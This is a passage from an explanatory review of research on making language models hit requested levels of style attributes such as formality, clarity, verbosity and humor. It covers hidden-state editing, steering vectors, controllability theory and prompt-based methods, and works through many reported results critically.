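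Matching all five scores exactly is hard. If each score had an independent 60 percent chance of being right, all five would be right only about 8 percent of the time. The success rate of 7.96 percent could therefore reflect fair control of each attribute. But it could also reflect very little control, because the unedited answers were already less than half a level off per attribute on average. Separate success rates for each attribute would help show how much control there was.

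The code results suggest that Pre-Control is better at setting an overall level than at setting attributes separately. It reached a score of 2 on all five attributes in 30.68 percent of cases, but reached 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 in only 2.77 percent. A general drop in quality can lower all five scores to 2, whereas the mixed target requires two scores to be lower than the other three. The uniform combinations are also among the most common in the model's ordinary answers, which probably makes them easier to reach.

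Zhang and colleagues excluded answers that matched the target before editing. This prevents a method from getting credit for doing nothing, but it also means the results don't show how often editing would make a matching answer miss the target. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the unedited model succeeds when asked a second time, though some answers that missed the target could then match it by luck.

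ArmoRM provided the scores used to train the value function and also graded the results, so the experiment shows control over ArmoRM's scores but not over how readers would rate the answers. Using ArmoRM for both also put prompting at a disadvantage, since the prompt contained only a general description of each scale. One published example shows why a human check would have been useful. A user asked for a command to create an account in Airflow, a program for scheduling computing tasks. The unedited answer was a single command, which scored 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity. Pre-Control raised both scores to the requested 2 by adding an explanation of each option, but it also changed the command. ArmoRM gave both answers 4 for correctness.

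More answers hit the first target when Zhang and colleagues showed the model its previous answer and asked the question again. After three rounds, nearly 80 answers had done so. To benefit from this, a user would need to check each attempt with a scoring model and stop at the first success. Even one round takes more than four times as much computing as generating an answer normally.

### Filling in the front between coherence and complexity

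Zhang and colleagues also used Pre-Control to map the Pareto front between coherence and complexity, counting more of each as better. They started with the 29 ordinary answers on the front, then used Pre-Control to aim for scores halfway between neighboring answers, beginning with the largest gaps.

They measured the result by its hypervolume, as in the MOC results. With two attributes, the hypervolume is the area of all the score combinations that at least one answer on the front equals or beats, starting from a fixed reference point. Suppose the front has two answers, scoring (4, 1) and (3, 2), and the reference point is (0, 0). The answers cover rectangles with areas of 4 and 6, which overlap by 3, so the hypervolume is 7. Adding an answer at (2, 2) doesn't change the hypervolume, because (3, 2) is better. Replacing (3, 2) with (3, 3) raises it to 10.

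| Method | Hypervolume | Answers on the front | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.03 | 29 | – |
| Grid sampling | 7.54 | 45 | 3.3 |
| Pre-Control | 12.66 | 69 | 0.4 |

Grid sampling took about eight times as long because it systematically tries many combinations of preferences. The size of Pre-Control's lead is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't give their reference point. In the example, the improvement from 7 to 10 is 43 percent, but measured from (2, 0), the same improvement is from 3 to 4, or 33 percent.

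The larger hypervolume is also weak evidence that Pre-Control hits its targets. An answer halfway between (4, 1) and (3, 2) would add only 0.25 to their hypervolume of 7, and the gaps in a front of 29 answers are usually much smaller. Most of the increase from 7.03 to 12.66 must therefore have come from answers that scored higher than requested.

Pre-Control may be more useful for making training data than for answering users, because a developer can discard the answers that miss their targets. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 samples produced with Pre-Control, so that its internal state would no longer need editing. The fine-tuned model reached a hypervolume of 16.81. Fine-tuning on the best of many ordinary answers required 50,000 samples and reached 15.27.

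### Steering vectors for several attributes

A steering vector is a simpler way to edit the hidden state. To make one, a developer usually averages the hidden states for texts that show an attribute, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first. While the model writes, software adds the resulting vector v to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets the size of the push, but the formula contains no target, so the developer has to measure which level each strength produces. Jin and colleagues did this for the average score on one trait at a time. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that averages can also hide misses inside the model. Methods that matched an internal target on average left individual tokens spread widely around it, while methods that calculated a separate push for each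 token had almost no spread.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why steering several attributes by adding their vectors together often fails. Some vectors are up to 2.8 times as long as others, so the longest can outweigh the rest. The vectors can also point in partly opposite or partly similar directions. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposite. In one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, so adding them partly cancels both. The vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of 0.46, so adding them pushes too far in the direction they share.

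MAT-Steer, from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learns vectors that avoid these conflicts:

h′ = h + G₁(h)v₁ + … + Gₘ(h)vₘ

Each G is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly a vector acts on a given token. Training favors gates near 0 when the hidden state already looks desirable, and vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. After the edit, MAT-Steer rescales the hidden state to its original length. On Llama-3.1-8B, it improved accuracy on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and social bias by 8.6 to 12 percentage points each.

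MAT-Steer's results on HelpSteer are less relevant to numeric targets. Nguyen and colleagues treated scores of 3 and 4 as desirable for all five attributes, including verbosity and complexity. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the one with the higher average across the five attributes won, so an answer could win by being wordier. MAT-Steer beat the best rival method 55.8 percent of the time.

ORBIT rotates the hidden state instead of adding to it, and needs no training beyond calculating a few directions from examples. It changes only the part of the hidden state that relates to the chosen attributes. For each token, it checks which of these attributes that part points away from, and turns it towards them without changing its length. In the simplest case, with two attributes whose directions are perpendicular, a hidden state that measures −3 on one and −4 on the other measures 3 and 4 after the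 rotation. The attribute with the most negative measurement gets the largest correction. A developer can also add an extra push when rotation alone is too weak.

Ghasemi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate from 0 to 10 how strongly answers showed the requested tones. On Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT raised the average rating by 2.31 points for one tone, 0.88 for two and 0.57 for three. Adding ordinary vectors raised the average by 1.95, 0.66 and 0.27. The judge gave unsteered answers higher ratings when it assessed several tones together, so there was less room to improve. For traits such as empathy and humor, ORBIT's gain fell more slowly, from 2.56 points for one trait to 1.83 for three.

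ORBIT worked very well when set to make answers more casual and less expert. It raised the casual rating from 1.50 to 8.19 and cut the expert rating from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100. This is an easier test than asking for an answer that is both concise and expert, because both changes favor the same kind of answer.

Ghasemi and colleagues also asked for more helpfulness, more coherence and less verbosity on 500 HelpSteer prompts. GPT-4o scored Llama-3-8B's answers using the original 0-to-4 guidelines.

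| Method | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Coherence (higher is better) | Verbosity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

MAT-Steer made all three attributes worse, even though Ghasemi and colleagues had retrained it to favor short answers. This doesn't refute the earlier results, because these competitors tested it on a different model and chose which layer to edit based on work on the earlier one. ORBIT did better, but it reduced verbosity by only 0.2 levels. A user who wanted verbosity 1 would still get answers about 1.5 levels too wordy.

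### What is lost when vectors act together

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested vectors for 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal or informal tone were among the easiest to produce. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest, perhaps because they affect some parts of a text much more than others. Many vectors that worked on short general questions had less effect when the model wrote a summary or an email.

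They then applied two vectors at once and compared each trait's score, from 0 to 100, with its score when steered alone.

| How the two vectors were combined | Change in trait score, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Change in trait score, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made perpendicular, then added | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Applied at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
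| Averaged at their usual strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Averaged at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Averaged at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and only the equal-length averages kept coherence above Subbiah and colleagues' threshold of 75. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found substantial overlap between the steering directions for the Big Five personality traits. But making the vectors for writing preferences perpendicular did not prevent the loss, which suggests that removing overlap is not enough.

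With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the requested traits. This is partly because Subbiah and colleagues averaged vectors of equal length and kept the total strength fixed, so each vector contributed a quarter of it. They suggest that a developer would have to increase the total strength as the number of traits grows, which means tuning it again for every combination. *Causal-Steer* (Wang et al., 2026), by contrast, reports continuous control of conceptual complexity and formality, and control of several attributes at once.

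The right strength also depends on the question. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) generated 1.4 million answers from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. A model judge found that only 11 to 23 percent of the answers showed the concept and still made sense, depending on the model and the type of vector. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because weak pushes had no visible effect and strong ones produced nonsense. The useful range was narrow for some concepts and wide for others.

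These low rates include results at many strengths that no developer would choose, so they underestimate what a well-tuned vector can do. This may also explain why Fan and colleagues had the least success with surface features such as emojis and capital letters, while Subbiah and colleagues found capital letters for emphasis among the easiest traits. Subbiah and colleagues tuned the strength for each trait, which would help most where the useful range of strengths is narrow. A numeric target is stricter than either test because the answer has to show the attribute at a particular level, rather than just show it.

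Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the hidden states of the first six tokens whether a push would be too weak, successful or too strong. On new concepts it scored about 0.7 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts the three outcomes equally. Using its predictions to choose which strengths to try, they found about 98 percent of the successes that an exhaustive search found, while generating 11 percent as many tokens. This supports Pre-Control's assumption that an early hidden state contains useful information about the finished answer. The classifier also reduces the computation needed to adjust the strength for each question, but it would have to learn to predict levels before it could help with numeric targets.

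*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering vectors for the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Prompting gave weaker control than steering but preserved the quality of the text, and combining the two worked best. Developers can use steering vectors only with models whose hidden states they can edit, which excludes most commercial models accessed over the internet. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes a different method, contextual steering, in which a seven-point scale sets the strength and the middle setting leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged.

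## Asking in the prompt for a formality score between 0 and 1

A user can ask for a formality score in the prompt, without training a model or editing its hidden state. In January 2026, Apple researchers and university colleagues tested whether the answer then has the requested score. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked language models for stories that were, for example, "25.65% formal" and scored each reply from 0 to 1. Their method comes from control theory, the branch of engineering used to keep systems such as aircraft and power grids in a desired state. They also released it as a toolkit for testing other models and attributes.

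### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

Cheng and colleagues separate three questions that users tend to run together:

- Reachability: can the model produce a given score from one particular starting prompt?
- Controllability: can it produce that score from every starting prompt?
- Calibration: does the score follow the number that the user requested?

The starting prompt is whatever opens the conversation, such as a greeting, before the user asks for a formality level. Write x₀ for this prompt, U for the set of things the user may type afterwards, and yₜ for the score of the model's reply after t turns. The reachable set contains every score that some series of inputs can produce:

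R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y }

The controllable set contains only the scores that are reachable from all starting prompts:

C(t) = the intersection of R(x₀, U, t) over every x₀

A single odd starting prompt could empty this set. Cheng and colleagues therefore also define a looser version, the α-controllable set, which contains the scores reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starting prompts. In their example, a conversation opens with nothing, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey", and the user then asks for a sentence of a certain length. If three of the four openings can lead to each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8, and fewer can lead to any other length, the α-controllable set for α = 0.25 consists of those four lengths.

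A model can be fully controllable in this sense and still fail to follow the request. For example, it might write at 0.9 when the user asks for 0.1, and at 0.1 when the user asks for 0.9. It can reach both scores, but a user who takes the numbers at face value will get the opposite of what they want. Cheng and colleagues found that two image generators could produce the whole range of color saturation, yet the correlation between requested and measured saturation was below 0.1. They therefore measure calibration separately, using two correlations and the average gap between request and result. One of the correlations uses only the order of the scores, so it measures rank control.

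### What 528 conversations can guarantee

Nobody can calculate the reachable set of a language model, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They divide the range of scores into N bins, draw a random request, hold the conversation and note which bin the final score falls in. The number of conversations, m, is large enough if

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

Here δ is the accepted risk of missing a bin that counts, and p is the probability below which a bin can be left out of the estimate.

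The formula comes from bounding the chance of missing a bin. If each bin comes up with probability at least p, one conversation misses a given bin with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent conversations all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the second term. The first term is needed because m conversations can visit at most m bins.

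For ten bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the calculation is:

log(0.05/10) / log(0.99) = −5.298 / −0.01005 = 527.2

That requires 528 conversations. Cheng and colleagues set p to 0.05 in their own experiments, which lowers the requirement for one starting prompt to 104. When they checked this figure on Google's Gemma3-4B, about 40 conversations were enough, so the formula gives a conservative estimate.

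With 95 percent confidence, the 528 conversations will have visited every bin that has a probability of at least 1 percent. A bin they never visited is therefore probably rare, but it may still be reachable. A bin with a probability of 0.1 percent would have a 59 percent chance of going unvisited. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) overstates the result when it says of an unvisited region that "no admissible sequence of interventions can push this model's output there".

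The guarantee also applies only to one combination of model, prompt wording, scoring model and type of starting prompt. Rewording the request could make a rare score common. If the scoring model scores formality inaccurately, the guarantee would still hold for its scores, but not necessarily for formality itself.

Testing controllability requires repeating the whole procedure from many starting prompts. With the study's settings (α = 0.1 and an allowed error of 0.05), the second formula in *GenCtrl* gives a minimum of 57. The published algorithm then keeps only the scores reached from every one. This is stricter than the definition, under which a score that 95 percent of starting prompts can reach belongs in the set. Such a score has only about a 5 percent chance of being reachable from all 57, so the method is more likely to underestimate a model's control than to overestimate it. In their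 later article, Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a version that keeps any score reached from a large enough share of the starting prompts.

Testing several attributes at once takes far more conversations. The five HelpSteer scales have 3,125 combinations of scores. If p were 1 in 3,125, the formula would require about 34,500 conversations for each starting prompt. Cheng and colleagues point out that fewer combinations matter when attributes are correlated, but they call the problem open and suggest very coarse bins, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

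### Formality with and without examples

The main experiment used three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. A fourth model, Mistral 7B, wrote conversation openings unrelated to formality. Cheng and colleagues then requested a random formality level, stated as a percentage, and a neural network trained to recognize formality scored the reply. If the score did not match the request, the model received an automatic message with the requested and measured levels and whether its text was too formal or too informal. This continued for up to five turns.

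The first request came in two versions. One contained only the instruction, and the other also had five examples, from "hey man how's it goin" at 0 percent to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" at 100 percent.

Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable after five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal text. Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered barely half the range. With the five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Examples helped Qwen and Gemma more than feedback did, as both models covered more of the range after one turn with examples than after five turns without. SmolLM3 covered more after five turns without examples than after one turn with them, so feedback helped it more.

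Qwen3-4B followed the numbers best, with a typical average error of 0.09. The sample conversations suggest that it did this by editing the examples it was given. When asked for 25.65 percent, it changed the 25 percent example, "Wow I'm so tired", to "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27 percent. After one correction it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24 percent. The model had a sentence of nearly the right formality to copy and changed a few words at a time, so it may have learned little about what 25 percent means in general. A user who wants a long explanation at 25 percent would need examples of long explanations that somebody had already scored.

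Feedback often made the models overshoot the target, especially Qwen and Gemma with examples, even though they were given both their score and the target and could have moved gradually towards it. Near the top of the scale, Qwen's score barely changed. Asked for 96.31 percent, it told the reader to proceed to the designated location "at once", then "immediately", then "without delay", and then "at once" again. All four versions scored between 99.62 and 99.64 percent. Few readers would notice a miss of about 3 points, but the model failed to find wording that would lower the score slightly.

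Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, this time without examples. Larger models could reach more of the range, but calibration improved little beyond 4 to 8 billion parameters. The 14B model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, a whole level on a scale from 0 to 4. The study compares this with an error of 0.33 for a model that picks its formality at random, but a model that always writes at 0.5, whatever the request, would do better than that and match the 14B model's average error of 0.25.

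The 14B model had some rank control, since its scores were correlated with the requested ones. The smaller Qwen3-4B did much better with examples than the 14B model did without them. Part of that advantage may come from feedback, because *GenCtrl* gives the 14B model's number of turns as five in one place and one in another.

### Characters, word lengths and odd numbers

A program can calculate exact scores for three other text attributes, so these scores don't depend on the accuracy of a scoring model. The results for the three small models come from requests with five examples and up to five turns.

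For strings of 1 to 10 characters, Qwen and Gemma usually produced the requested length. Gemma had the largest controllable set, covering 80 percent of the lengths. SmolLM3's accuracy varied widely with the conversation opening, though the openings were irrelevant to the task.

Average word length was much harder to control than formality. The requests ranged from 2 to 10 letters, and the controllable sets covered 61 percent of that range for Gemma, 18 percent for SmolLM3 and only 7 percent for Qwen, the best model on formality. Qwen tended to write stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Part of the difficulty is that few natural English sentences average 9 or 10 letters a word. The five examples were also poor. Four average between 3 and 4 letters, and the fifth, "Stop redistribution!", averages 9 but has the label 10, so the models had no examples of 5, 6, 7 or 8.

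The simplest task was writing an odd or an even number. Qwen did this perfectly. SmolLM3 was usually right but still failed the controllability test because its success depended on how the conversation had started. This matters to developers because a request can reliably fail after a few openings even when the average success rate is high.

In a separate comparison without examples, larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones on string length and average word length, and performance on word length improved suddenly at 4 billion parameters. In most of these tests, the models always picked the most probable next token. When Cheng and colleagues added some randomness to the choice, as most chatbots do, the scores followed the requests less closely, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

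### Words in place of numbers

If models are bad at "25 percent formal", a user might do better to ask for "slightly formal". *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested verbal requests at ten levels for anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. The researchers measured conciseness by word count. For the other attributes, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and chose the one that showed more of the attribute. The Elo system, which ranks chess players, turned those choices into ratings. If two answers' ratings differ by 100 points, GPT-4 should pick the higher-rated one 64 percent of the time. Human annotators' choices closely matched the ratings' predictions.

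Zhou and colleagues chose descriptions by their measured effect rather than by the ordinary meaning of the words. For each model and attribute, they tried about 20 descriptions, measured the answers and kept the ten that came closest to evenly spaced levels. They also tested descriptions chosen on other models, and a single list for every attribute, from "extremely not" to "extremely". The table shows GPT-4's average error, apparently in steps of the ten-level scale.

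| Attribute | Descriptions chosen for GPT-4 | Descriptions chosen on other models | One fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

The errors in the first column are small as a result of calibration. With the fixed list, which is closest to what an ordinary user would type, the error at least nearly doubled for every attribute and was nine times as large for conciseness. Models also interpreted the descriptions differently. For formality level 3, the best description was "Highly Inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "Neural", presumably a misprint of "Neutral", for Llama 2 70B. Even the order of the descriptions could differ between models.

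GPT-4 had the lowest error for anger, formality and understandability, but smaller Llama models had lower error for happiness, and Llama 2 70B had lower error for conciseness. Within the Llama 2 family, the largest model did better than the smallest on understandability and conciseness but worse on anger, happiness and formality. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The finding most likely to still hold is that words need to be calibrated for each model.

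A newer experiment tested how a model turns words into numbers. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, that architects should spend "slightly", "moderately" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and had the model set the percentage. With ten such words, 6,620 runs and two settings for randomness, the model distinguished far fewer levels than the words suggest. At the less random setting, with no information about the current percentage, the typical answers took only five values:

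| Words | Typical share of time for innovation |
|---|---|
| moderately | 45% |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| the four words from considerably to dramatically, and drastically | 60%, 65% or 70% |

Stronger words generally led to larger numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.845. An exception was "moderately", which produced a smaller share than "slightly", perhaps because the model treated it as advice to be moderate. The more random setting gave six values instead of five.

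The effect of each word also depended on the starting share. When the prompt stated that innovation already had 75 percent of the time, all ten words led to 80 percent. At 89 percent, "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" each left the share unchanged in all 30 runs, while "drastically" usually raised it to about 91 percent. If writing works in a similar way, "slightly more formal" would have a different effect on a text message than on a legal letter. Most people would probably want that, but it would make the word useless as a fixed setting.

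When Tabach asked for an exact percentage, Haiku reproduced it every time. But the task was to allocate working time, so the model only had to copy the number into a form. To write a story that is 60 percent formal, it has to choose dozens of words without access to their combined score. The result therefore doesn't show that numbers work better than words for writing. Tabach also had no human comparison, and people might well give "slightly" and "somewhat" the same number.

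Verbal instructions work well when they describe something concrete. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (March 2026), Xu, Xu and colleagues tested requests at three degrees of detail on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For example, they could ask a model to make a text more redundant, to paraphrase each point immediately, or to include the characters "(i.e.,". They scored the results out of 4 on a measure combining the requested feature, obedience to the rest of the instructions and fluency. On Gemma-2-9B, prompts scored around 3 at every degree of detail, while the score of the best method that edited hidden states fell from 2.94 for the broadest requests to 1.72 for the most specific. Xu and colleagues didn't ask for numeric levels, but their results suggest that a developer who offers a formality setting could translate each level into specific instructions, such as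 whether to use contractions or slang, and then measure what each set of instructions produces.

### Evidence from larger models

No published study seems to have repeated the formality test on the largest models of 2026. Amo Alonso and Pavone still used Gemma3-4B as their example when they returned to the subject in November. The error of 0.25 may not apply to models that are many times larger and much better at following instructions, but the problem may persist in them, since calibration on formality had almost stopped improving well before 14 billion parameters.

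The closest evidence comes from the reading-difficulty experiment by Zhou and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland. It used GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer commercial models but still the smaller or faster versions. All three came within about a tenth of the requested word count on average, but most passages written from a single prompt fell outside the requested range of school grades.

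The errors followed a pattern. At the two easiest of five levels, the passages were about 2 to 3 grades too easy. They were around 6 grades too hard at the middle level and 9 to 12 grades too hard at the top two. Going from the second level to the third should have made a passage two grades harder, but the measured difficulty rose by roughly ten. The levels were therefore in the right order but badly spaced. Each model had only 38 passages, but the error curves for all three had the same shape, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Such a regular error is also easy to correct, because a developer who knows the third level comes out too hard can ask for something easier.

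The Tampere program corrected most of the errors in fewer than two rounds of editing, which is surprising after the overshoots in *GenCtrl*. This is probably because the program discards an edit unless it brings the text into the band or closer to its middle, whereas in the formality conversations each new reply replaced the previous one even if it was further from the target. The program also checks that names, numbers and keywords have survived.

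This method needs a score that software can calculate after every edit. Scoring formality and clarity would require a model, which would make errors. Requesting levels for both would also complicate the rule for accepting an edit. A slider that acts while the model is writing, as in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, avoids the repeated edits but still has to be calibrated.

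## Requesting two levels at once, such as clarity and politeness

Asking a model for a specific level of one attribute often weakens its control over another. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues measured this effect in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (January 2026). They prompted models for levels from 0 (none of the attribute) to 4 (as much as possible). They tested each attribute alone and then in a pair: humor with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. They chose attributes that earlier research treats as distinct and that users might want to set separately.

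The main experiment used Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. Each model wrote brief arguments for a claim, continued short stories, and turned a few data fields, such as an athlete's name and team, into a description. Each task had 75 items.

### Turning five answers into one correlation

For each item, the model wrote five answers, one for each level. GPT-4.1 compared them two at a time and chose the one that showed more of the attribute. It judged each of the ten pairs in both orders, because an answer's position can influence the verdict. An answer earned one point for winning both times and half a point if the verdict changed with the order.

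Labroo and colleagues first tried asking a judge to rank all five answers at once. In their humor test, one judge model put the answer it saw first in last place 67 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

Suppose the ten comparisons for one item produce these points:

| Requested level | Points | Requested rank | Judged rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
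| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, compares the two sets of ranks. With n answers and no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8

Swapping two pairs of neighbors lowers the correlation from a perfect 1 to 0.8. A completely reversed order gives −1. Random orders average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for five answers. The reported figures are averages over the 75 items.

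Labroo and colleagues requested two attributes at once, holding the second at a fixed level while varying the first from 0 to 4, and repeated this for all five levels of the second. In another version, they chose the second attribute's level at random for each answer. The fixed version is a better test of interference because even if politeness makes every text a little less clear, five equally polite answers can still run from least to most clear. When politeness varies at random, a very polite answer at clarity 3 might be less clear than a blunt one at clarity 2, so some of the ordering errors may come from a real link between the attributes rather than from interference.

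### The cost of a second request

The table shows the correlation for each attribute, averaged over the three tasks. "Paired" means the prompt also fixed a level for the other attribute in the pair.

| Attribute | Llama, alone | Llama, paired | Gemma, alone | Gemma, paired | Qwen, alone | Qwen, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
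| Clarity | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Politeness | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Formality | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Assertiveness | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Every average fell, but by very different amounts. Llama lost about half its control over humor, while Qwen lost very little. Counting each model, attribute and task separately, 48 of the 54 drops were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and five of the six exceptions were Qwen's. Some significant drops were too small for a user to notice, such as Gemma's fall from 0.98 to 0.97 for formality in arguments.

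Formality was the least affected by adding a second target. In arguments and stories, the correlations for Gemma and Qwen were still 0.96 or 0.97 when the prompt also set a level of assertiveness. This may be because formality depends on visible features such as slang and contractions, and because both very casual and very formal writing are common. In the short descriptions, however, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.77 for Gemma and from 0.96 to 0.88 for Qwen.

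Llama's descriptions of an athlete on the Georgia team show this interference. When the prompt asked only for humor 0, Llama plainly stated that he was on the team. When it asked for humor 4, Llama wrote a joke comparing his team spirit to the peach cobbler at the local diner. When it asked for humor 0 and persuasiveness 3, Llama repeated the joke word for word.

The level of the second attribute sometimes mattered greatly. In Gemma's descriptions, the correlation for assertiveness was 0.86 when formality was fixed at 4 but only 0.28 when it was fixed at 0. An average over all five fixed levels hides such low correlations, so a developer who offers both settings would need to test the combinations separately.

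A model can also follow one request and neglect the other. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, calls this a common result of asking for several style attributes together. The same thing happened in Gemma's stories when the prompt set both clarity and politeness. The correlation for politeness fell only from 0.98 to 0.86, while the correlation for clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.35.

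### Why clarity is hard to set

Clarity was the hardest of the six attributes to control, and the results varied widely between tasks.

| Model | Arguments, alone | Arguments, politeness fixed | Stories, alone | Stories, politeness fixed | Descriptions, alone | Descriptions, politeness fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
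| Qwen | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Gemma's fall from 0.92 to 0.35 in stories is clear evidence of interference, because the model, task and judge stayed the same. The politeness level made little difference, with a correlation for clarity of 0.37 at politeness 0 and 0.29 at politeness 4. The extra request itself seems to have caused most of the loss, since control should have been much better at politeness 0 if polite phrasing had been obscuring the text.

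The clarity of Llama's arguments didn't follow the requested level even when the prompt set nothing else, so interference from a second request can't explain the failure. The correlations averaged −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.52, almost exactly what randomly ordered answers would produce.

One possible reason is that developers train models to be clear. Most ordinary text has a humor level of 0, but text with a clarity level of 0 is impossible to follow, and a model would rarely produce it. Even in HelpSteer2, where the answers were deliberately varied, few were confusing.

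*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes a loosely similar failure, in which a model was asked for stories that it would itself consider improbable and only 11 of 29 pairs changed in the intended direction. But a model may be unable to estimate how probable its own story is, so this is weak evidence that it resisted the request. Gemma and Qwen followed clarity requests well in stories, so their training hasn't made them unable to vary clarity. Their training could still discourage unclear writing more strongly in an argument, where the purpose is to explain, than in fiction.

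Another possibility is that some texts are too short to vary much in clarity. It is hard to state an athlete's team in one sentence at five levels of clarity without garbling the facts. This fits the weak results for descriptions, though Gemma controlled politeness almost perfectly (0.97) in the same short texts. It doesn't explain the gap between Gemma's results for arguments and stories, since the published samples of both are usually about a paragraph long.

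The model and the judge may also use different definitions of clarity, since neither the prompts nor the judge's instructions defined it. A clear argument could have simple words, a full explanation or a tidy structure, so a longer explanation might improve clarity by one definition and reduce it by another. Even with written definitions, the annotators for HelpSteer2 agreed less about coherence than about helpfulness.

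Some of the data support this explanation in particular. When Gemma wrote descriptions at politeness 4, its correlation for clarity was −0.44, so the judge tended to find answers less clear when the requested clarity was higher. A smaller Gemma model with 4 billion parameters had a correlation of −0.33 when it wrote arguments with only clarity requested. A model that ignored the number, or a judge that chose at random, would give an average near 0, and with 75 items, chance would rarely produce an average below about −0.12. A reversed order means that the model responded to the number, but in a way the judge considered less clear.

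Correlations near 0, such as Llama's in arguments, don't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three would leave the answers in no consistent order. To learn more, researchers could have people write the same argument at five agreed levels of clarity and check whether GPT-4.1 orders the versions correctly. If it did, the model would be a more likely cause than the judge or the task.

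Defining each quality more specifically in the prompt might also help. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025), Llama 3 8B received numeric levels for personality traits and then answered a questionnaire. For openness, the correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was 0.49 when the prompt described the trait in general terms and 0.82 when it described specific aspects of it. Openness is abstract, much like clarity, but answering a questionnaire is easier than writing a text at a chosen level. For clarity, a prompt could specify how many technical terms to leave unexplained or whether to state the main point first.

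### A perfect order with every level wrong

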